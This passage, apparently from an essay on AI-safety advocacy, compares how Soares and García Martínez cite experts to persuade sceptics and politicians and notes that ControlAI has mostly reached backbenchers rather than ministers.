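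A small change in delivery can determine whether citing experts threatens a listener's status. Soares recommends asking people who dismiss the danger what they know that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI companies don't, which openly places them below the experts. García Martínez gives politicians nearly the same list of names to read, so they can notice the gap privately. Nobody seems to have compared how well the two approaches work on sceptics.

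Some listeners may feel accused however tactful the advocate is. A backbencher who has never thought about AI loses nothing by learning that it could be dangerous, but a technology minister who has spent three years courting AI companies would have to conclude that she had made a serious mistake. García Martínez's remark that she herself was once surprised by the facts would be little comfort to the minister.

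ControlAI has hardly tested its method on ministers. By lgonza's count, Britain's technology department had at least 314 meetings about AI with the AI industry and its supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025. In that time, ControlAI had no meetings with the department and about one with a minister anywhere in government. ControlAI's supporters are mainly backbenchers, peers and members of the devolved legislatures, who have the least power to regulate AI and the least reason to be defensive.
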